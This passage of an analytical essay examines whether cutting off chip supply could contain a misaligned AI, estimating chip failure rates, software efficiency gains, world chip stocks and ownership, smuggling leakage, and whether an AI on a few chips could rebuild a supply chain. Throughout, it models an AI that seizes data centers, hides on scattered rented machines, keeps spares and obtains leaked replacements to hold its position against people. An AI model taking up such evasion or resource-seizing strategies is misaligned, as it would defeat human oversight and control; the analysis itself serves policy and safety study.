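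Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. Before the adjustment, they fell by a factor of 31 per year in the top group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 in the bottom group. A new ability may be expensive at first because nobody has yet tried to provide it cheaply. If so, an AI at the frontier of ability could have a few years of rapid savings, followed by slower savings.

### Measurements on fixed hardware

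Prices are only an indirect measure. Tests that run old and new models on the same chips better match the situation of an AI that can't get new chips. Most of these tests measure energy rather than chip time, but energy should be roughly proportional to chip time if the chips draw roughly constant power.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured the energy that successive generations of models used to answer chat and reasoning questions. With the hardware held constant, it found a gain of 3.1 times from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as similar to their own factor of about 3, but theirs is an annual figure. If the gain of 3.1 times took two years, it comes to about 1.8 times a year.

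More recently, Yang and Armour (2026) tested 86 open-weight models, released between July 2024 and August 2026, on seven benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding and other skills. They sorted the models into three groups by memory needs and compared those in each group on the same hardware. Every system handled as many requests at once as it could, as a busy commercial service would.

They found no clear improvement in the average model's energy efficiency. The estimated energy used per point of benchmark score rose by 7% to 77% a year across the three groups, but all three trends were consistent with no change. Developers seem to have used better software mainly to raise scores. When one non-reasoning model replaced another of the same family and size, the new model typically scored 7.6 points higher for about the same energy.

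In the three groups, the most efficient model used 32, 12 and 5 times less energy per point than the oldest. Spread over the whole period from the oldest model to August 2026, these gains come to about 5, 5 and 2 times a year. No model released after April 2026 improved on these records.

Energy per point doesn't measure the energy needed for a fixed ability, so a weak model that uses very little energy can do well on it even if it can't do the work the AI needs. The middle group's twelvefold gain may also come partly from comparing newer models that don't reason with the group's oldest models, which were all reasoning models and used a lot of energy.

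Current models can differ in efficiency by more than a year's progress. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b, from August 2026, used 27 times as much energy with reasoning on as Google's Gemma-4-26B, from April, used with reasoning off, and Granite scored slightly lower. An AI that started with an inefficient design could make one large saving by copying a better one, but it could not repeat that saving every year. An AI that already ran efficiently could not make the saving at all.

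### A range for the efficiency factor

Tadepalli needed an estimate of how fast running efficiency improves to study whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. He gave half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3.2 and the other half to three training estimates: the 2024 study of language models, a similar study of image recognition, and the small part of past progress that doesn't depend on scale, about 1.1 times a year. The combined estimate is 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

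He points out that the running and training estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post that questions how to interpret such figures, also lists three sources with halving times of about 6 to 8 months. But one measures training at a fixed level of text prediction, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on prices. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that training and running improve at the same speed, and with DistilBERT the two differed by a factor of 20.

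Software reduces the chips needed to run a model of fixed ability by a factor of 1.5 to 7 a year, as a reasonable range, with 2.5 as a single guess. The low end is a little below the gain in *Intelligence per Watt*, and the high end is close to the upper limit for the best-value models on GPQA Diamond. Even at 1.5, break-even attrition is 33% a year, well above the estimated losses from chip failures alone. The range assumes that the AI can adopt better models as well as better code. If it keeps its present parameters, its gains will come mostly from one-time steps, such as moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would let it do about 1.4 times as much work for the same energy.

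The compute needed to train a model to a fixed ability falls by an estimated factor of 2 to 50 a year, with a best guess of 6 to 10. This reduces the AI's need for chips only when it trains a new model, and a tenfold reduction in training compute wouldn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run that model.

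## Whether efficiency gains continue without new chips

The measured rates of software progress come from years when developers had ever more computing and more people looking for improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the computing used for notable AI models grew 4.1-fold annually. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. An AI denied new chips would have a fixed or shrinking stock of them and perhaps no human researchers, so its software might improve more slowly than the 2.5-fold a year estimated for running a model.

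An AI without new chips might still have access to people's progress. People would still have their chip factories, and if they kept publishing research and releasing model files, the AI could use the results. Its position would be much harder if they stopped publishing and it had to find every improvement itself.

### Gains that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested how much of the past progress depended on growing computing power. The researchers reversed the modern features of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed to predict text equally well. These features included the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the way the model tracks word order. Most of the features improved efficiency less than twofold. Together with the move from the older LSTM design, the features made training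 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Published estimates for three improvements the researchers didn't test raise the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times.

The researchers trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. But transformers with and without the newer features improved with size at nearly the same rate, so those features seem to save about the same share of computing at any scale.

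The researchers extrapolate these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for training in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times as large.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | No |

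At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years. The researchers conclude that limits on computing may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

This would affect an AI with a large fixed stock of chips less than it first appears. If such an AI had been using LSTMs at the 2023 scale and then discovered the transformer, it would have gained the full factor of 352 at once. It would miss only the extra advantage that developers got by using the same design in ever larger training runs, which the historical averages include.

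A rough way to leave it out is to count only the improvements made after the transformer, at a fixed 2023 scale. The last two rows of the table multiply to about 10, or 1.5 times a year from 2017 to 2023. Part of that gain came from a better balance between model size and training data, which corrected a mistake that developers can correct only once. Without that correction, the rate is 1.2 times a year, which gives a break-even attrition of about 15%. Some of the remaining gains may be older than 2017, which would make the rate lower. But the count leaves out better data, reasoning and everything discovered since 2023.

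Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme case to show how scale could limit software:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A above 100 does not increase capability.

They also offer an explanation that is more hopeful for the AI. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing would look for different algorithms and could test them at the scale they meant to use. Academic labs already do this to some extent.

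Training efficiency at a low, fixed level of ability has improved fairly fast. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6. That leaves a factor of about 100 for software over seven years, or 1.9 times a year. His split between hardware and software is a guess. He attributes the largest part of the software gain, a factor of 8, to better data.

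### Learning from larger models

Byrnes thinks distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen about threefold a year. The small models improve because their teachers do, and they eventually pass scores that used to require a much larger model. If this is right, the savings depend on somebody continuing to build better teachers, which has so far taken more chips.

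A commenter objected that distillation helps only once. Small models suddenly get much better when developers first use it, but after that the gap between small and large models should stay about the same from one generation to the next.

Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distills Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills the better Claude Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models might get the same scores, because the second learned from a better model. The cost of running a model with those scores would then have fallen by more than half, even though the distillation method was the same. The commenter largely accepted this for distilled models of a fixed size.

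Byrnes's reply answers the objection, but it also suggests that an AI without new chips could soon use up this source of efficiency gains. The AI could distill itself into a smaller model, and perhaps do so again with better methods. But it would have no larger model to learn from, so each further reduction would probably make it less capable.

An AI with no stronger model to learn from might still get better training data by thinking for longer. If it had spare chips, it could spend months working out careful answers and then train a smaller model to reach them quickly. Byrnes lists this kind of distillation, from long reasoning to short reasoning, as one source of better data. The AI could also use self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go from games against itself. These methods work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and would help less with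 deceiving people or running a business.

Nobody has measured how much of the fall in running costs comes from distillation. Byrnes presents his explanation as a proposal and says he has no experience training language models.

### Computing for experiments

Developers also need chips to find improvements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much computing past discoveries took. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. Where the original papers gave enough detail, he added up the operations used in all the reported experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

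The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, mostly because they did the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. But some of these needed many chips at once, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training across GPUs, which needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

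Barnett then found that a cap equal to the operations used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He therefore doubts that caps alone would slow progress dramatically. He expects researchers under a cap to stop unpromising experiments earlier and to look for improvements that suit small systems.

However, the need for computing was growing. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The next table shows how long that many operations would take on different stocks of H100s, assuming the chips reach 40% of their top speed.

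| H100s used for experiments | Operations in a year | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours |

An AI hiding on 100 chips could do little research of this kind, but one with 100,000 could do a great deal. If the hardware needed for this research kept growing at the same rate and the AI lost 9% of its chips a year, a stock of 100,000 H100s would fall below the median requirement after a little over five years, in about 2033. The requirement may never grow that much, since researchers probably ran larger experiments partly because they had more hardware.

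The catalog also understates the resources needed for discovery. It leaves out unpublished failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works in large models. It covers only pretraining, and only what open developers disclosed.

Barnett's result is largely consistent with the evidence on scale. A team discovered the transformer using eight GPUs, but most of its benefit came later, in much larger training runs. Other improvements are hard to recognize in small tests. For example, Byrnes notes that finding a better balance between model size and data took many large training runs.

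Chips used for experiments also can't do the AI's other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The AI in the earlier example, which holds 100,000 accelerators and needs 10,000, could divide its chips similarly, with 90,000 free for research. But better software could free at most the other 10,000, so its computing for experiments could never grow by more than 11%. The world's stock of AI chips, by comparison, has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. An AI with a slack of 1.1 would have only 9% of its chips for research, and would lose those first as its hardware failed.

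### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

An AI short of chips might compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers' effort can replace computing. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, to examine how the ratio of computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

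The elasticity of substitution measures how easily computing and labor can replace each other in research. If it is above 1, they can do so fairly well, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research, however much there is of the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 in their basic model, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing.

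Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the leading models. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford:

number of experiments ∝ computing for research / computing for one leading model

With this change, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra thinking without extra experiments produces no progress.

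The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies research used about nine times as much computing as the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio has changed a lot over time, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

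Even if experiments have to be full-sized, they might become easier for an AI that only wants to keep its present abilities. A company's leading models keep growing, so each full-sized experiment takes more computing. But an AI with a fixed task needs less computing for a full-sized training run as its methods improve. If the computing needed for each run halved every year while the AI lost 9% of its chips, it could run 1.8 times as many full-sized experiments each year as the year before. An AI that wanted to become more capable wouldn't have this advantage.

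### Research by the AI itself

If an AI can do AI research, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which can look for further gains. But improvements also get harder to find. Tadepalli describes the balance between these effects with the "efficiency returns", which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. Efficiency could improve faster and faster on fixed hardware if this number is above 1, but progress slows if it is below 1.

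He estimates the returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also cites estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 from image recognition and 1.89 from language models. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the limits that matter most under chip denial, those on computing for training and experiments.

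But an AI denied chips only needs software gains to exceed hardware losses, and they could do so for years even while progress slows. The table applies Tadepalli's equations to an AI whose efficiency factor starts at 2.5. It assumes that the AI can do all the research itself, that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work, and that no chips fail.

| Efficiency returns | Yearly factor after a tenfold gain | After a hundredfold gain |
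|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.07 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

With returns of 0.8, the AI would make its first tenfold gain in a little over three years, and its efficiency would still be growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. With returns of 0.45, the same gain would take 14 years, and efficiency would end up growing too slowly to offset a 9% annual loss of chips. Losing chips would also slow the research. In this model, 9% fewer chips means 9% fewer automated researchers, which lowers the growth rate of efficiency by 9%.

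The starting rate may be too high. An industry with thousands of human researchers achieved the factor of 2.5, and an AI that lost their help might start well below it. In Tadepalli's full model, people always have to do some of the research tasks, and research stops if nobody does them. An AI that was good at most of the work could still make little progress if it was bad at one essential part.

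Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close present systems are to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their figures, progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That gain comes to 9% a point when spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which is well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but also think the gain per point is rising.

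Other figures, all reported by AI companies themselves, suggest the same trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. However, more code or more computing used for coding does not necessarily mean faster research.

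METR tested AI agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. If this holds for other research, an AI working alone might quickly find the easy efficiency gains and then make little further progress.

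A reasonable estimate is that a capable AI with a large fixed stock of chips, having to make its own discoveries, would become 1.2 to 2.5 times as efficient each year for the first few years, with 1.5 as a single guess. The low end is the rate of improvement since the transformer was introduced, excluding the correction to model size. The high end assumes that the efficiency of running models keeps improving at its present rate. An AI with few spare chips could fall below this range, while one that can read new human research could stay near the top.

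### How much software could still save

The limits on some efficiency gains are easy to calculate. Byrnes points out that a GPU can't do more than 100% of its possible arithmetic and that a model can't store its parameters in less than one bit each. A commenter on his post lists large training runs that reached between 38% and 55% of the hardware's top speed. An AI that started at 40% could therefore gain at most a factor of 2.5. Cutting each parameter from 8 bits to 1 would save at most a factor of 8, so the two together could save at most a factor of 20. The real gain would be much smaller, because existing chips aren't built for 1-bit arithmetic and models lose accuracy at such low precision.

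Byrnes guesses that this kind of tuning could make a hastily written system 20 times as efficient, and a system that engineers had already worked on for months perhaps 3 times as efficient. Companies have to keep retuning their software for new chips and larger clusters, and much of that work only keeps efficiency from falling. An AI that kept the same chips wouldn't have to start again each year, although it would have to adapt as some of them failed.

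Savings in one part of a system also run out if other parts don't improve. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for two necessary processes whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose an AI's work consists of two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute. Eliminating the compute used by one process would only double the overall efficiency. To keep improving, the AI would have to reduce the compute used by every demanding part of its work.

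Larger savings would have to come from smaller models or better designs, and no one has derived a limit for those. The human brain is often used as a reference point. Estimates of its computing power vary enormously, but a common one is about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. If that is right, software might eventually do one person's thinking on one accelerator. This would be a large saving for an AI that uses many accelerators to do one person's work, but not for one that uses only a few.

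The main published estimate of the total remaining efficiency gain comes from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Forethought, 2025). They put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a factor of a million to ten quadrillion), counted from when AI can automate AI research. At 9% annual attrition, each order of magnitude would offset about 24 years of chip losses, so even the low end would make chip denial useless against an AI unless its chips failed faster as they aged.

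The evidence for that estimate is weak. Davidson and Houlden call their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. One of them explained in a LessWrong comment that the estimates of gains beyond the brain's efficiency came from asking various people to guess how large the gains would be and having others review the answers. The same author called the allowance for all other possible improvements "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the published range.

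The estimate also includes gains that make AI more capable with the same computing, which don't necessarily let a given task run on fewer chips. If the low end applied to a fixed task, work that now takes 10,000 accelerators would need a hundredth of one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, gives an even larger figure of 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before physical limits, but that includes gains from better chips and more of them, so it doesn't apply to a fixed stock.

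Past savings are probably a better guide. Over seven years, software improvements made it about 100 times cheaper to train a model as good as GPT-2, and gpt-oss-20b does better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, though its file is 25 times smaller. Neither case had clearly reached its limit. But both started from early designs with a lot of room for improvement, and an AI that took over a well-run data center would start with many of those improvements already made. A limit of 10 to 1,000 times seems plausible for efficiency gains in running an AI at its present ability, with 100 as a rough middle value. This is a guess from a few examples, and the true figure could easily lie outside the range.

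## How many chips the AI holds, needs and could still obtain

Attrition and software progress determine how an AI's slack changes from year to year. Its starting slack depends on how many chips it can use and how many its purpose requires. Nobody can know either number in advance to within a factor of ten, so most of the estimates here give only an order of magnitude.

### The world's stock of AI chips

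By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with about as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, the chips in service had less: the equivalent of about 16 million H100s if chips start running three months after sale, or about 12 million if they start after six.

These figures are in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* weights each chip by its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. This works well for adding up computing power, but it undervalues some older chips. An A100 counts as only about 0.3 of an H100, though the version with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold as large a model as an H100 can.

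The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the total stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

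Growth this fast makes the stock very young. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the total ever sold grows at the same rate, so a year ago it was 1/2.5, or 40%, of what it is now. In general:

share of computing power less than t years old = 1 − 1/2.5^t

This gives 60% for one year and 84% for two. The real stock at the end of 2025 was even younger, because sales had grown faster before then. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which means two thirds of it was less than a year old. Its quarterly sales records add up to only about 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2023, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. The records don't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because so few of the chips were old.

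The age of the stock matters because chips may start to fail faster after about six years. The table shows how much of the remaining stock's computing power would be in chips more than six years old if people cut off the supply today and no chips failed.

| Years after the cutoff | Share more than six years old |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 100% |

An AI would therefore have about four years before aging affected much of its stock, but many of its chips would then wear out at around the same time. The owners have bought most of their computing power in the past two years, so these losses would be only slightly more spread out than those of a single batch.

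### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, owned nearly a quarter.

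The largest sites have grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has about 1.5 million, and Meta expects to have more than twice as many at its Hyperion site by January 2028.

The companies that develop the leading AI models use a smaller share of the total than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025.

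| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million chips, or 38% of those in service if 16 million were running. Much of the rest was used to recommend posts and advertisements, run other companies' models or do scientific work.

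OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies. An AI that gained control of either developer would run in buildings owned by other companies, which could disconnect it without having to restrict its supply of replacement chips. An AI inside Google wouldn't have this problem, but it would have to share the company's chips with cloud customers and advertising systems, and the customers would notice if it took over those chips as well.

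### How much the AI could use

| What the AI controls | H100 equivalents, order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Machines scattered among many owners | 1,000 |
| One large cluster | 100,000 |
| One leading developer's chips | 1 million |
| Several large companies' chips | 10 million |

The first row is a guess about how many chips an AI could use without attracting attention. The AI could rent 1,000 H100s for about $18 million a year at the December 2025 price of $2.10 an hour each, or $24 million after the roughly 30% rise in rental prices that Epoch AI reports for 2026. Many ordinary companies spend that much on computing. But the AI would lose the rented chips as soon as it stopped paying or the cloud company found out what it was.

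The second row's cluster of 100,000 chips is large but no longer exceptional. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is about that size and has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. The third row is close to the estimates for individual developers, and the fourth is about twice what Google owned at the end of 2025.

Chip denial seems most relevant to the middle two rows. To stop an AI on scattered machines, people would mainly have to find it, and cutting off its chip supply would help little. An AI with 10 million chips would control several of the world's richest companies, and it's hard to see how people could lose control of those companies but keep control of the companies' suppliers.

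### Training a model and running one

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He therefore argues that governments that want to restrain AI should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterward, they would have to control every small cluster that could run it. They also couldn't rely on its developer to delete it, because nobody can easily prove to another government that no copies remain.

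The largest open models are about one terabyte each, according to Barnett. Storing one takes 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working memory, so 10 to 20 chips per copy is a reasonable estimate for a large model today. A smaller or more compressed model would need fewer.

| Accelerators | Copies at 10 chips each | Time to do 25,000 chip-years of training |
|---|---|---|
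| 1,000 | 100 | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3 months |

The last column assumes that training a leading model takes 100,000 accelerators for three months, or 25,000 chip-years, and that smaller stocks of chips could train one just as efficiently. An AI with 1,000 chips could run a hundred copies of itself but couldn't realistically train a successor of the same size unless training methods improved a lot. If they improved sixfold a year, as some of the estimates for training suggest, the AI would do better to wait two years before starting, because the training would then take less than nine months.

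With batching, 100 copies might do the work of thousands of people. Byrnes considers a more efficient future AI that would need no more than about one chip to match a person, including the ability to keep learning on the job. But Barnett notes that the large gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it reflects current methods. If future systems had to keep training as they worked, each copy could need many more chips than a copy does today.

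### Whether a few chips could rebuild industry

If a handful of chips is enough to run a capable AI, it might also be enough to start rebuilding the chip industry. Byrnes argued about this with a commenter on one of his essays, using a simple case in which all humans died at once and left behind an AI as intelligent as John von Neumann. He supposed that the AI ran on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controlled two robots. Whenever the robots scavenged another chip and panel, the AI could run another copy of itself, and the robots could also build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes expected the AI to run a semiconductor supply chain eventually, since nothing would force it to hurry.

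The commenter argued that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. When Byrnes asked what exactly would break, the commenter replied that the power grid would fail within days and that the AI would have no power for its chips at most two weeks later.

Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them clean and cool. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. Students have built $20,000 robots that can vacuum and cook a meal when a person controls them remotely, and one robot could repair another.

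The commenter then admitted overlooking the assumption that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. So the estimate of weeks or months applies to an AI that depends on the grid, and Byrnes made the stronger case about an off-grid AI.

An AI with a large stock of chips couldn't avoid the grid so easily. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, while a typical rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so one chip running constantly would need about ten panels and a good battery. A site with 100,000 accelerators might use 100 to 140 megawatts, which would take 1.4 to 2 million panels. The commenter's worry about electricity is reasonable for an AI large enough to train models or compete with people, but much less so for one trying to survive on a few chips.

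Starting with a single chip would also be risky. At an annual attrition rate of 9%, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of failing in the first year. With five chips, the chance of losing all of them in that year would be less than 1 in 100,000 if they failed independently. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a strong reason to keep a few spares, but not necessarily thousands.

Byrnes thinks the AI could find hundreds of millions of GPUs in big data centers, but that figure is probably at least ten times too high. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's count of about 7 million GPUs from its two main recent generations by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the larger number, since even a few million GPUs would be plenty to scavenge.

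He also thinks a minimal chip industry would be much simpler than the present one, which has been optimized for cost. Electron-beam lithography draws circuits with a beam of electrons instead of light. Its machines can make finer patterns than ASML's and are far easier to build, but they are too slow for companies to use for mass production. An AI could make up for this by filling huge warehouses with them. It would then not need ASML's very difficult technology, but it would still need pure silicon, chemicals and somewhere to build millions of machines.

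Byrnes and the commenter still disagreed about how long rebuilding would take and how much computing it would need. The commenter had earlier guessed that if AIs took over before automating the economy, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. The commenter also expected the first transformative AI to need more computing than Byrnes expected. Neither had good evidence for a particular number. The time matters because chips that last for decades are enough for a 20-year project but not for a 300-year one, unless the AI has an enormous number of spares.

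The example also assumes everyone is dead, so nobody is trying to withhold chips or looking for two robots and a solar panel. Living people could easily confiscate them if they found them. The argument therefore shows that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop a tiny, undisturbed AI. It doesn't show that a few chips would let the AI win a conflict, which is a much stronger claim.

### Slack for each purpose

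The next table combines the four possible holdings with rough estimates of what the AI needs for three possible purposes. To keep running, it needs 100 chips, enough for ten copies in different places that use ten chips each. To hold its position against people, it needs a tenth as much computing power as they have, out of a world total of 50 million H100 equivalents. To build its own chip supply, it needs a million chips, for example to control 100,000 robots at ten chips per robot. The second and third estimates are little more than guesses.

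| Chips held | Slack for running | Slack for holding its position | Slack for building a chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 2.5 | 10 |

An AI with 100,000 chips could raise its slack 10,000-fold without improving its software if it gave up on securing a chip supply and only kept itself running.

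In this table, only an AI with several companies' chips can hold its position, and not for long. People's computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if that continued, a slack of 2.5 would fall to 1 within a year even if none of the AI's chips failed. In an emergency, people could reassign chips that normally show advertisements, and they would have strong reason to do so. If most of their chips went on showing advertisements instead, the AI might need much less than a tenth of people's computing power. An attack that needs only a fixed number of chips, such as one using biotechnology, is an exception because the AI would not have to keep up with people's computing power.

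A slack below 1 wouldn't make building a chip supply impossible. The AI could direct fewer robots and take longer, as in Byrnes's example, but it would have to finish before too many of its chips failed. If each robot needed only one chip, the project would need 100,000 chips, and the second row's slack would be 1 instead of 0.1.

### How large a leak would matter

An AI could keep its stock of chips from shrinking by obtaining enough replacements. At the present growth rate, chips sold in the past year make up 60% of the stock's computing power. Replacing a 9% annual loss of the entire world stock would therefore take 0.09/0.6, or 15%, of one year's output. At the more likely loss rate of 2%, it would take about 3%.

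An AI that held only part of the stock would need proportionally less. The next table uses the projected stock of 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. Companies would have bought 30 million of these during the year.

| Chips held | Replacements needed at 9% loss | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million (all) | 4.5 million | 15% |
| 10 million | 900,000 | 3% |
| 1 million | 90,000 | 0.3% |
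| 100,000 | 9,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.0003% |

To make an AI with 100,000 chips lose computing power, people would have to keep more than 99.97% of new computing power from it. If output kept growing, they would have to block an even larger share the following year. Newer chips are also more powerful, so the AI could replace its losses with fewer of them. Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, so 3,600 of them would cover a loss of 9,000 H100 equivalents. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 800,000 that Broadcom shipped that quarter.

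Past chip controls have leaked much more than this. In a study that Epoch AI cites, Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024 despite American export controls, though this figure is very uncertain. That equals nearly 4% of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year. By the earlier leakage formula, 100,000 chips a year would sustain a stock of 1.1 million at 9% annual attrition, about as many as a leading AI developer uses. Even 1,000 chips a year would sustain a stock of 11,000, or 50,000 if only 2% failed each year.

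The comparison probably overstates how many chips would reach a misaligned AI. Chinese companies wanted the chips for ordinary business, and many traders were happy to sell to them. Governments that believed they were in a conflict with an AI would police sales far more strictly, and most traders would presumably refuse to supply it if they knew it was the buyer, though they might not know. If a cluster of 100,000 chips lost 9% of them a year, a leak of 100,000 chips a year would have to fall about 11-fold before the cluster began to shrink. At 2% a year, the leak would have to fall 50-fold.

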